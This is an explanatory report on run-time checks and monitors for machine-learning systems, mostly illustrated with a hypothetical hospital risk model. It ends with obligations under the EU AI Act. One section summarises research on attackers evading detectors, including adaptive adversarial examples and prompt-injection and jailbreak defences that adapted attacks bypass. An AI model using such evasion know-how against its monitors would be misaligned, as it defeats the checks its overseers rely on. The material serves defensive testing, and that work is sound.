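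For one set, images of growths in the bowel, the costs were illustrative and based largely on American figures. A correct detection cost $635, a failed one $6,735, and always calling a clinician $1,925. If the model is right with probability a, relying on it costs 635a + 6,735(1 − a), which is below $1,925 only when a exceeds 79%. The model was right on 87% of familiar images but on only 33% to 74% of images from other sources, so calling a clinician was cheaper only for the unfamiliar images.

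Without a monitor, the system became more expensive than always calling a clinician when about 40% of inputs had shifted. With a monitor, this happened at about 90%. Improving the detector reduced the estimated cost more than improving the model by the same amount.

### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the value | Staff know the cause and the exact correction, as with a thermometer that sends Fahrenheit | A guess enters the record as a measurement |
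| Use another source | An independent source measures the same quantity | The same fault affects both sources |
| Withhold the output | A wrong answer would do more harm than no answer | Staff read a missing score as a low risk |
| Switch to a simpler method or controller | The simpler one needs fewer or more reliable inputs | It uses the faulty value too |
| Stop safely | A machine cannot continue reliably and has a safe place to stop | It stops where it blocks others |
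| Ask a person | Someone has the time and information to decide | Too many requests arrive at once |
| Retrain the model | The change is real and lasting, and correct answers are available | The model learns the fault |

When the oxygen sensor slips and reports 84%, software cannot correct the reading because the true value is unavailable. The heart monitor can supply the pulse but not the oxygen level. The software should therefore withhold the risk score and prompt a nurse to reattach the sensor. In the meantime, the ward could use a paper score, in which nurses add up points for abnormal vital signs. But the paper score would also be wrong if the nurse copied the 84% onto the form.

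A language model might decide for itself whether to answer, ask for more information or leave the decision to a clinician. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) examines this choice when evidence is incomplete, and cites earlier work showing that a model can diagnose well and still fail to abstain when it should. A hospital should therefore test a model's abstentions separately from its diagnoses.

### What people do when a model withholds its answer

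Designers often assume that when a model gives no answer, people decide as they would without the model. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them.

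The clinicians first treated three patients without a model and then six with one. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see either all of the model's predictions or only some, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. The table gives the results for conditions where the model's prediction was wrong or the system withheld it.

| | No model | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
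|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The increase in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, while the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. The predictions that remained visible may also have drawn clinicians' attention to other conditions.

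The share of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher than without a model among the 181 clinicians who had not used such tools before, and 2 points higher among the 78 who had. The experienced group also included more physicians and older people, so experience may not explain the difference. Every clinician treated the patients without a model first, so tiredness could account for part of the decline from that baseline. The study used written cases, and its system had information about which predictions were wrong that no real system would have.

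In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) found that people were better at judging whether wildlife photographs contained an animal when they learned that the model had deferred to them but did not see its prediction. The system passed a photograph to a person when the model's score fell within a range that the researchers had chosen to maximise accuracy while deferring on about 1% of images.

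A difference between the tasks may explain the results. Bondi and colleagues asked one yes-or-no question per photograph, so withholding the prediction left no partial answer that could mislead anyone. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians saw predictions for some conditions but not others. The hospital should therefore explain a missing score, for example with "No score: oxygen reading unreliable. Risk unknown. Measure again." It should also measure whether nurses then check those patients as often as before.

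### When the fallback fails

A fallback that works for one alarm can fail when many arrive at once. In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation that they are making the safest choice. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that some replies came late, which added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, told the cars to park and returned them to their depots in waves.

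The confirmation procedure dated from Waymo's early operations and had worked in smaller outages. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that stopped taxis could block emergency responders. If a car needs the mobile network to ask for help, a single outage can both create the need for help and prevent the car from getting it. A comment from Stanford CIS points out that some stopped taxis blocked others, so clearing the streets could require moving them in a particular order. Stopping can therefore be safe for one car but unsafe when a whole fleet does it. A law may require operators to be able to stop a system,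 but they still have to work out where and how to do so safely.

The hospital could face a similar backlog. Suppose its staff can review 30 alarms an hour, and a broken laboratory connection produces 200 an hour for three hours. The 510 alarms still waiting at the end would take another 17 hours to review. By then, most of the 24 hours that the risk scores cover would have passed. The software should instead send one alarm about the connection, and the wards should switch to the paper score once the queue passes a set length. Waymo is making a similar change by giving its cars information about outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively.

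### Waiting before an alarm and before resuming

Some alarms disappear within seconds, so software can wait for a fault to persist before raising one. Suppose a check detects 90% of faulty sensor readings and flags 5% of good ones. If it raises an alarm only when at least two of three readings fail, it detects 97% of lasting faults and raises false alarms in 0.7% of cases, provided the errors are independent. Errors often aren't independent, because the same cause can affect every reading. For example, a patient with an irregular heart rhythm may trigger the same false alarm each time.

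Waiting for a second failed reading also delays the alarm, by at least ten minutes if readings are ten minutes apart. The hospital can accept this delay for a doubtful pulse, but software should immediately block a score with the wrong patient's identifier.

Resuming output after an alarm needs a separate rule. If the software withheld a score only while two pulse readings differed by more than 15 beats per minute, a difference that moved between 14 and 16 would make the score repeatedly disappear and reappear. The software could instead restore the score only after the difference had stayed below 8 beats per minute for ten minutes.

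Alarms can stop even though nobody has fixed the cause. A loose cable, for example, can work for an hour and then fail again. This is one reason to keep a function off until someone has inspected it, much as Boeing's revised software keeps MCAS off for the rest of a flight after the sensors disagree. After a laboratory fault, the hospital could require a successful test on a sample with a known result. It should then recalculate the scores it withheld or based on wrong values, starting with the patients who seem most at risk.

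### When a fault becomes the new normal

An alarm can also stop because the reference data have come to include the faulty results. Suppose the hospital compares each day's potassium results with those of the previous four weeks. When the new analyser adds 0.3 mmol/L to every result, the drift test raises an alarm. After two weeks, half of the reference data contain the error, so the measured difference is only 0.15 mmol/L. After four weeks it is zero, although every result is still 0.3 mmol/L too high.

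Calibration data have the same weakness. Suppose 50 of the 999 calibration records contain Fahrenheit temperatures and have the most extreme scores. A new Fahrenheit record then raises an alarm only if it ranks among the top five of the 51 Fahrenheit records, which has a probability of about 10%. If only ten calibration records were in Fahrenheit, the probability would still be just 45%.

Retraining can hide a fault more thoroughly, because the model adapts to it. If the hospital retrained its model on the shifted potassium results, the scores might look accurate until a technician corrected the analyser, and then they would be wrong again. The better response is to test the same blood samples on both machines and, if the difference is constant, subtract it. Retraining suits real changes, such as the new sepsis treatment.

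In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest recalibrating monitors at set intervals as part of maintenance. In the heart-disease example, clinicians' diagnoses also become new training data after a monitor checks them for tampering and poor quality. A schedule alone would not protect the hospital, because recalibrating during an undetected fault would make the fault part of the reference.

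Hospital staff should review flagged records before deciding which to keep in the updated reference, because leaving them all out would also remove genuine patients with rare diseases. Each new reference would then cover a narrower range of patients, and the check would raise more false alarms for those outside it. Staff should also compare new data with both the original reference and the updated one.

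## Testing the checks before relying on them

The hospital should test every check before relying on it, and again after any change to its threshold or reference data, because such a change affects what the check misses. Staff should write down the threshold and the results they would accept before each test, because a poor result is easy to excuse once they have seen it.

### A test plan

The easiest test is to inject known faults into good records. The hospital could convert 300 temperatures to Fahrenheit, swap the two blood pressures in another 300 records and backdate some heart rates by nine hours. Staff know which records they altered, so they can count exactly how many the checks miss. They can also vary the size of a fault, for example by adding 0.1, 0.2 and then 0.3 mmol/L to a day's potassium results, to find the smallest shift that the drift test detects. Staff should introduce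 the faults where real ones would arise, such as in the messages from the thermometer, because altering the finished records doesn't test the software that converts readings and fills gaps.

Testers can inject only the faults they think of. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) argue that the alterations testers usually make to images are unlikely to occur naturally or have little to do with the images' content. They used a generative model to produce unusual but plausible images, and searched for those that a detector most confidently accepted as normal. This revealed weaknesses that earlier tests had missed. The hospital could similarly search its records of children for those that the check rates as most typical of adults.

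A hospital often has records of patients unlike those a model was trained on, because developers exclude some patients when they build it. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, recommend testing detectors on three kinds of real but unusual patient: those excluded by a fixed characteristic such as age, those excluded by something that can change, such as being on a ventilator, and those with a new or rare disease. If a hospital has too few excluded patients, it can leave a group out of the training data, rebuild the detector and test it on that group.

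Zadorozhny and colleagues compared six detectors on intensive-care records from Amsterdam. One detected both confirmed and suspected COVID-19 patients with an AUROC above 0.90, while three others only exceeded 0.70 for COVID-19 patients. They recommend examining which values made a record look unusual. If a check flags a six-year-old because of a rare ward code rather than the child's heart rate, it may miss a child on another ward.

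Simulation can show what happens after an alarm. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes tests that run the same scenario with and without a monitor, then count the dangerous events the monitor prevented and the times it intervened unnecessarily. The hospital could replay a past week's data through a copy of its software with the laboratory connection switched off, and count how many alarms would reach each ward.

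A check must also avoid flagging good records, so the hospital should replay some with harmless changes, such as an extra decimal place or a renamed ward. It should count false alarms separately for patients who later deteriorated. Zadorozhny and colleagues warn that detectors can flag members of a rare class as unlike the training data. Suppose a check flags 10% of the good records from the 4% of patients who deteriorate, but only 0.1% of the others. Its overall false-alarm rate is about 0.5%, which looks acceptable, but the software withholds the score for one in ten of the patients who most need it.

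The harmless data should resemble the data the system will receive. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) studies detectors that use a language model's internal workings to identify signs of a jailbreak, an attempt to bypass the model's safety rules. It examines whether a threshold set on a curated collection of harmless requests still works on requests like those in live use, at false-alarm limits of 5% and 1%.

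The last test is a silent trial, in which the check runs on live data and logs its alarms but nobody acts on them. Staff can measure false alarms well by reviewing a sample of the alarms, but misses are harder to measure because they are rare among the unflagged records. If a check overlooks 10 of 100 bad records a day and leaves 18,915 records unflagged, staff who review 1,000 of the unflagged records will find an overlooked one only about half the time. A silent trial also cannot show how nurses respond to a withheld score, so the hospital could follow it with a trial on one or two wards.

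### Keeping the tuning data out of the test

Suppose engineers tune a check on 500 records with Fahrenheit temperatures, then test it on 500 more of the same kind. The check can score perfectly by flagging any temperature above 90. The hospital wanted to know whether the check detects unusual records in general, but this test shows only that it detects Fahrenheit temperatures. On children's records, it might do no better than chance.

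In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) trained a classifier to separate normal images from one set of odd images, which it did almost perfectly. Its average accuracy fell to 68% on a third set that it had never seen, where guessing would give 50%. They therefore recommend using three sets of data: normal data, odd data for tuning and different odd data for the test.

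Each method went through this three-set test in 308 combinations. Methods with more freedom to adapt to the tuning data had the most inflated results in the ordinary two-set test. No method reached an average accuracy of 80% on realistic images. The networks are old, but Lee and Kang found the same problem in 2026.

Even choosing a few settings can fit a detector to one kind of anomaly. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned a three-setting detector in different ways. When they tuned it on random noise, its AUROC was 0.960 on surface textures and 0.712 on NINCO, the hand-checked images of unfamiliar classes. When they tuned it on slightly altered training images, the figures were 0.860 and 0.794. A buyer could prefer either version, depending on the test set.

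The proposed remedy needs no anomalies from outside the training data. Engineers leave some classes out of that data, train a model on the rest and tune the detector to flag the classes left out. They repeat this with other randomly chosen classes and use the settings that work best on average. The method helped most with detectors that have many settings, and its results were generally comparable to those from the benchmark's own tuning images. But it requires training the model many times, which would be expensive for a large language model.

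The hospital could leave out patients with kidney disease, then those with heart failure, and so on. It should also keep at least one kind of anomaly, such as the children's records, unused until the settings are final. If staff adjust the check after seeing its results on those records, the records have become tuning data and the hospital needs new ones for the test.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

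A detector's score on odd inputs does not show whether it makes the system safer. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore compare the whole system with and without the monitor. Let S be a score for how safe the outcome is and M a score for how well the system does its job. Write f for the model, m for the monitor and f* for a model that is always right. Averaged over all test cases,

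safety gain = S(f with m) − S(f)

residual hazard = S(f*) − S(f with m)

availability cost = M(f) − M(f with m).

Safety gain is the danger the monitor removes, and residual hazard is the danger that remains. Their sum is S(f*) − S(f), the danger of using the model alone. Availability cost is the useful work the system no longer does because of the monitor.

In the simplest version, every error is equally dangerous and every rejected output is safe, so each measure is a count divided by the number of test cases. Suppose, for illustration, that the hospital tests its check on 1,000 records and compares each risk score with the one the model gives after staff correct the record. It counts a score as wrong if the two differ by more than 0.1.

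| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores shown to nurses | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong scores withheld | 0 | 30 |
| Correct scores shown to nurses | 950 | 855 |
| Correct scores withheld | 0 | 95 |

The safety gain is 30/1,000 = 0.030, the residual hazard is 20/1,000 = 0.020, and the availability cost is 95/1,000 = 0.095. The check removes three-fifths of the hazard but withholds about three correct scores for every wrong one.

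The result depends on the assumption that withholding a score is perfectly safe, but in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians missed more treatments when the system withheld a prediction. Suppose the hospital gives a correct score a safety value of 1, a wrong score 0 and a withheld score 0.9. Withholding a wrong score then gains 0.9 and withholding a correct score loses 0.1, so the safety gain is (30 × 0.9 − 95 × 0.1)/1,000 = 0.0175. If a withheld score is worth only 0.7, the gain is −0.0075, and the check makes the hospital less safe. The break-even value is 0.76.

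Guerin and colleagues found in a driving simulator how much such choices matter. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and a model had to find the pedestrian in camera images so that the car could brake. A monitor stopped the car when an image had too little contrast or when an object appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. They ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, rain and sun flare.

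They first checked, image by image, whether the monitor flagged the model's errors. The monitor looked good on this test, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. They then measured accidents and driving time. Accidents happened in 15% of the runs without the monitor. The monitor prevented only half of these accidents, and availability fell by 80%.

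A false alarm on one image stopped the car for the rest of the run, which helps explain the difference. If 6.5% of images triggered a false alarm at random, the first would come, on average, about 15 frames into the 220-frame run. The accident figures are less certain, since 15% of 53 runs is only about eight accidents.

The second test on a drone that had to find an emergency landing place showed a similar problem. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when the researchers judged each candidate landing zone separately, but only 0.108 when they compared the zones that the drone finally chose with and without the monitor. Rejecting a good zone could be dangerous because there might be no other, and in some cases the monitor made the outcome worse. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) has since used the three measures for another driving monitor.

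### A test on runway images

Dario and colleagues applied the measures to their three kinds of monitor for software that finds the runway during a landing. The software's model was a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector.

The images came from LARD, a public collection made largely with Google Earth. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images met the researchers' written operating conditions, and the researchers discarded the rest. A team should therefore run its operating-conditions check on its training data too. The researchers trained the model on 6,410 images of 22 runways, validated it on 1,458 images of five others, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways.

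The monitors worked as follows:

- The operating-conditions monitor used the aircraft's position and its roll, pitch and yaw. It rejected an image if any of these lay outside the range for a normal approach, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway. It did not check the weather, because the collection has no weather data.
- The out-of-distribution monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (here, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejected an image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training images.
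- The out-of-model-scope monitor read signals from the last layer of the network before its output. It had stored the ranges of these signals for correct detections in training, and it rejected an image if the new signals fell outside them.

The researchers counted the model as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, reported a runway that was not there, or placed the runway too inaccurately. By this strict standard, it was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others.

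| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejected images on which the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | not applicable |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| Operating conditions and out-of-distribution | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
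| Operating conditions and out-of-model-scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| Out-of-distribution and out-of-model-scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

All three monitors together caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 39% of the images the model got right. The best pair was the operating-conditions and out-of-model-scope monitors. It caught as many errors as the operating-conditions and out-of-distribution pair and rejected fewer of the images the model got right.

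Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because the gain from a combination nearly equals the sum of the separate gains. This holds better for the pairs than for all three, which together gained 0.097, while their separate gains add up to 0.127. If the monitors had caught errors independently, the three together would have gained 0.102, so they overlap about as much as chance would predict.

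The monitors compare less favourably with random rejection. Since the model was wrong on 20% of all images, about 20% of randomly rejected images would be errors. The operating-conditions and out-of-distribution monitors did barely better, with errors making up 22% and 21% of the images they rejected. Only the out-of-model-scope monitor, at 38%, was clearly good at finding errors. This comparison somewhat understates the value of the operating-conditions monitor, because an aircraft outside the approved approach should not rely on the model even when the model is right. The availability cost still counts such a rejection as a loss.

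In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The aircraft's position data stayed the same, so the operating-conditions monitor could not detect the corruption. The table shows selected results as shares of all images.

| Corruption and severity | Model wrong | Errors caught: out-of-distribution | Errors caught: out-of-model-scope | Errors caught: both | Good images rejected: both |
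|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, large | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.047 | 0.816 | 0.184 |
| Out-of-focus blur, medium | 0.421 | 0.421 | 0.094 | 0.421 | 0.579 |
| Fog, medium | 0.261 | 0.199 | 0.057 | 0.211 | 0.602 |
| Out-of-focus blur, small | 0.246 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.105 | 0.317 |
| Frosted-glass blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.062 | 0.112 | 0.214 |

The out-of-distribution monitor caught every error in the first two rows because it rejected every image. It rejected every image in five of the 15 conditions. With medium out-of-focus blur, the model was still right on 58% of the images, but the monitor rejected them all. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruption is rare.

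The out-of-model-scope monitor added little when corruption was obvious. One likely reason is that it examines only the runways the model detects, so it has nothing to examine when the model detects none. It was more useful with medium frosted-glass blur, where each monitor alone caught about 0.06 and the two together caught 0.112. Together they still missed 71% of the errors.

The researchers judge that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the three kinds, so more advanced ones might perform much better. The study also treats each image separately, whereas a real aircraft receives a sequence of images. One false alarm in that sequence might make the pilot abandon the landing, just as one false alarm stopped the car in the simulator. The test used one small model, synthetic images and a single type of object,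 with no real weather. It does not show which monitors would help a hospital, where most inputs are tables of numbers and a nurse can repeat a measurement.

### How many trials a rare miss requires

Suppose the hospital injects 300 faults and the check catches them all. If the check misses a share p of such faults, the chance of catching n independent ones in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049. A check that misses 1% of faults would therefore pass the test without a miss about 5% of the time, and a worse check less often. So the result supports, at 95% confidence, a miss rate below about 1%. It does not support a miss rate of zero. In general, the upper limit after n trials without a miss is

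p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The hospital needs about 3,000 trials without a miss to support a miss rate below 0.1%, and about three million to support a rate below one in a million. A single miss in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 1% to about 1.6%. At a miss rate of 1%, a hospital with 100 bad records a day would miss an average of one a day.

The formula requires independent trials. If all 300 Fahrenheit readings come from one thermometer, the hospital has tested the same fault in the same message format 300 times. If they come from 30 devices, ten from each, and the check catches either all or none of each device's readings, the hospital has only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is 9.5%.

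The runway images have the same weakness. Dario and colleagues kept all images of a runway in the same part of the data because they are so similar. Suppose a monitor caught all 2,212 errors in a test. If the errors were independent, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 0.14%. If they came from 79 runways and the monitor would always catch either all of a runway's errors or none of them, the limit would be 3.7%. The right limit would probably lie between the two.

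The limit also applies only to the kind of fault that staff tested. Detecting three hundred Fahrenheit readings provides no evidence that the check would detect swapped blood samples. If staff repair the check after a miss, they need new trials, because they have fitted the check to the old ones.

### When someone tries to get past the check

These statistics assume that faults arrive at random, but an attacker will look for inputs that the check misses. Suppose a check has a 99% chance of stopping each manipulated input, independently of the others. After 300 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

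Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause model errors, has shown this problem repeatedly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from seven recent papers and got past all of them with attacks that took the detector into account. According to *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017), five of the ten worked well against attacks that did not.

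Later defences often failed in the same way. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that researchers circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, and later all 13 that they examined from 2018 to 2020. Some defences do hold up, but they have limitations. Training a model on altered inputs makes it more robust, but this is difficult with large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and does not carry over to other kinds of attack. Other methods offer mathematical guarantees, but typically only for changes even smaller than those people fail to notice. The paper concludes that no current defence combines practical robustness, guarantees and scalability.

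Defences for language models have a similar record. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. One tested eight defences against indirect prompt injection, in which a language model treats text in a document as an instruction. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than half the time against all eight. The other study reported attack success rates above 90% against 12 defences, including some against jailbreaks. A hospital whose language model reads referral letters from outside would have to consider this risk.

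Attackers can also target a sensor's input, for example with printed patches that cause a camera-based detector to miss an object. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that attacks adapted to existing defences can substantially bypass them, although the defences ranged from one that remained robust to one that was easy to bypass. The more robust defences used complex or partly random models, or relied on properties that patches have in common.

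Some recent detectors have done better in tests that adapt the attack to each detector. *Learning to Verify* (2026) reports that its detector separated attacks from clean images better than the strongest alternative on all three datasets, and that far fewer attacks got past it. The title refers to "signatures" that guide the detector's training, but a version without them did even better in a matched comparison, so the advantage over other detectors seems to come from another part of the method.

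Other results provide less evidence about how a check would perform against a determined attacker. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combined three signals from an image classifier: its energy score, how close its decision is to changing, and whether its answer stays the same when the image is flipped or cropped. The combination had the best average AUROC among 15 methods on attacks against four classifiers. But Gursoy and Mansard state that those attacks targeted the classifier and were not designed to evade the detector.

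A hospital should therefore assume in its tests that the attacker knows how the check works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on protecting Google's language model, argues that tests with fixed attacks can overestimate security because a well-resourced attacker will adapt to the defence. *GraphRectify* (2026) follows this rule by testing its own detector with attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector together. The hospital would need qualified security testers, a copy of the system not connected to patient care, and permission for the testers to use every detail of the check.

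The testers should attack the whole system, including the fallback. A manipulated record does harm only if the model misreads it, the check accepts it and a nurse acts on the score. An attacker who cannot get past the check might still trigger so many alarms that staff switch the check off. A test of the check alone would miss both the protection the nurse provides and the risk of an overloaded alarm queue.

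Defenders of run-time checks reply that a check can be worth having even if a skilled attacker can defeat it. Many attackers reuse published methods and never study the check. *Beyond AUROC* tests against such attackers, while acknowledging that those who know the detector are a stronger threat. Failed attempts also trigger alarms. If the hospital blocks a sender after three alarms, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has only about a 3% chance of succeeding before the block. This protection disappears if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the check or keep changing accounts.

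*Beyond Pattern Matching* also argues for combining checks. It says that the defences that survive adapted attacks tend to rely on things an attacker cannot easily change, such as where a text came from, and that several independent signals are harder to evade together than one stronger signal. To falsify a pulse, for example, an attacker would have to make the finger sensor and the heart monitor show the same wrong value. But if both readings pass through one server, an attacker who controls the server can change both.

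## What general AI law and standards require

A team that has measured a check's misses and false alarms still needs to know which rates are acceptable. A hospital in the European Union would look first to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The Act requires high-risk systems to cope with faults and keep logs, and requires their providers to monitor them in use, but it specifies no detection method, detection rate or false-alarm rate. It leaves such details largely to technical standards, and the European standard on robustness is unfinished.

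### Which documents are binding

| Document | Who writes it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Law, such as the AI Act | Legislators | Binding, with penalties |
| Harmonised standard | European standards organisations, at the European Commission's request | Voluntary, but gives a presumption of conformity once the Commission cites it |
| International standard | ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
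| Guidance | Regulators and public agencies | Not binding, but can show how an authority reads the law |

The articles of an EU law impose duties. The numbered paragraphs before them, called recitals, explain the articles' purpose. A court can use a recital to interpret an unclear article, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

Under a presumption of conformity, authorities assume that a company meets a legal requirement if it follows the standard covering that requirement. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, each cited standard will have an annex that maps the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses. A company can use another method, but the presumption then doesn't apply and the company must show that its method is good enough.

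A missing standard can also prevent manufacturers from assessing their own products. Some EU product laws allow self-assessment if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards. Under the AI Act, as amended in July 2026 by the Digital Omnibus on AI, manufacturers of high-risk products may use this option only if they have applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's technical requirements. Robustness is one of these requirements, so these manufacturers need an outside assessor until a harmonised standard or Commission specification covers it.

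### What the Act requires of a system in use

The Act puts most duties on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and fewer on the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that uses a risk model on its wards is a deployer, and it is also the provider if it built the model itself. The model would probably be high-risk, because software that guides treatment is usually a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

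Article 15(1) requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The consistency requirement gives providers a reason to check for drift, although the article does not mention drift tests.

Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings. It emphasises problems that come from interaction with people or other systems, which would include a nurse swapping two blood samples or a thermometer sending readings in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. Technical and organisational measures to provide this resilience are mandatory. The article mentions redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, as one option but does not require it.

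Developers of systems that keep learning in use must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. In the hospital, this duty would cover the feedback loop that arises when nurses measure high-scoring patients more often.

The phrase "as resilient as possible" sets no numerical threshold. A supplier that blocks implausible temperatures and one that trains its model to tolerate them could both argue that they comply. The article also does not specify whether a check that misses 10 of 100 bad records is good enough. The wording still has some force because Article 8 requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a supplier would find it hard to defend leaving out a one-line range rule that all its competitors use.

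Recital 75 comes closest to describing a run-time check. It mentions, only as an example, mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies occur or when it operates "outside certain predetermined boundaries". Such a mechanism needs a check that detects the anomaly or the crossed boundary. The provider has to decide where the boundaries lie and establish that an interruption is safe. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues on withheld predictions gives reason to doubt that it is.

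Article 15(5) deals with deliberate attacks. It requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulated training data and inputs designed to make a model err, but again gives no method or rate for detection. Machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks, while the Act treats attacks under cybersecurity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to reconcile the legal and technical terms in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. A supplier that promises "robustness" should state whether it has tested resistance to accidents, attacks or both.

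### Logs and monitoring

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after its release and monitor its operation. The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. For the hospital's model, the provider must decide whether to log only that an alarm occurred or also the rule, value, threshold and response. Without those details, staff could not work out later why the software withheld a score.

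Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Six months is too short for some drift tests. A hospital that wants to compare this January's alarms with last January's needs at least a year of logs, and it must comply with data protection law if it keeps them that long.

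Article 26 also requires the hospital, as a deployer, to ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Sending a six-year-old's record to a model for adults would probably breach this duty. The hospital must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If these contain no alarm limits, the hospital has to set its own. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

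Article 72 requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system that collects and analyses data on the AI system's performance throughout its life. The provider uses these data to evaluate whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. This duty could be a reason to run a drift test, review labelled cases or do both, but the article prescribes neither. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

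The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan. The Omnibus removed that power to give providers more flexibility. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

### When the duties apply

The Omnibus left Articles 12, 15, 19 and 26 unchanged but postponed them. Its official text amends Article 113, so that these duties apply from

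- 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring;
- 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, under the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

If the hospital's model is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, the later date applies. Older documents can be misleading about the dates. For example, a 2024 brief from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, gives transition periods of two and three years, the first of which ends in August 2026.

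The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The duty to monitor products after their release is in Article 72, which belongs to a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so in practice the duty probably takes effect only when those rules do.

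Legislators postponed the duties partly because the standards were late. The Commission first proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of support tools, including harmonised standards (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). The final law sets fixed dates instead. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) therefore advises companies not to count on another extension.

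If a supplier sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, the Act's duties apply to that model only once its design changes significantly. This exemption also covers later units of the same model. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

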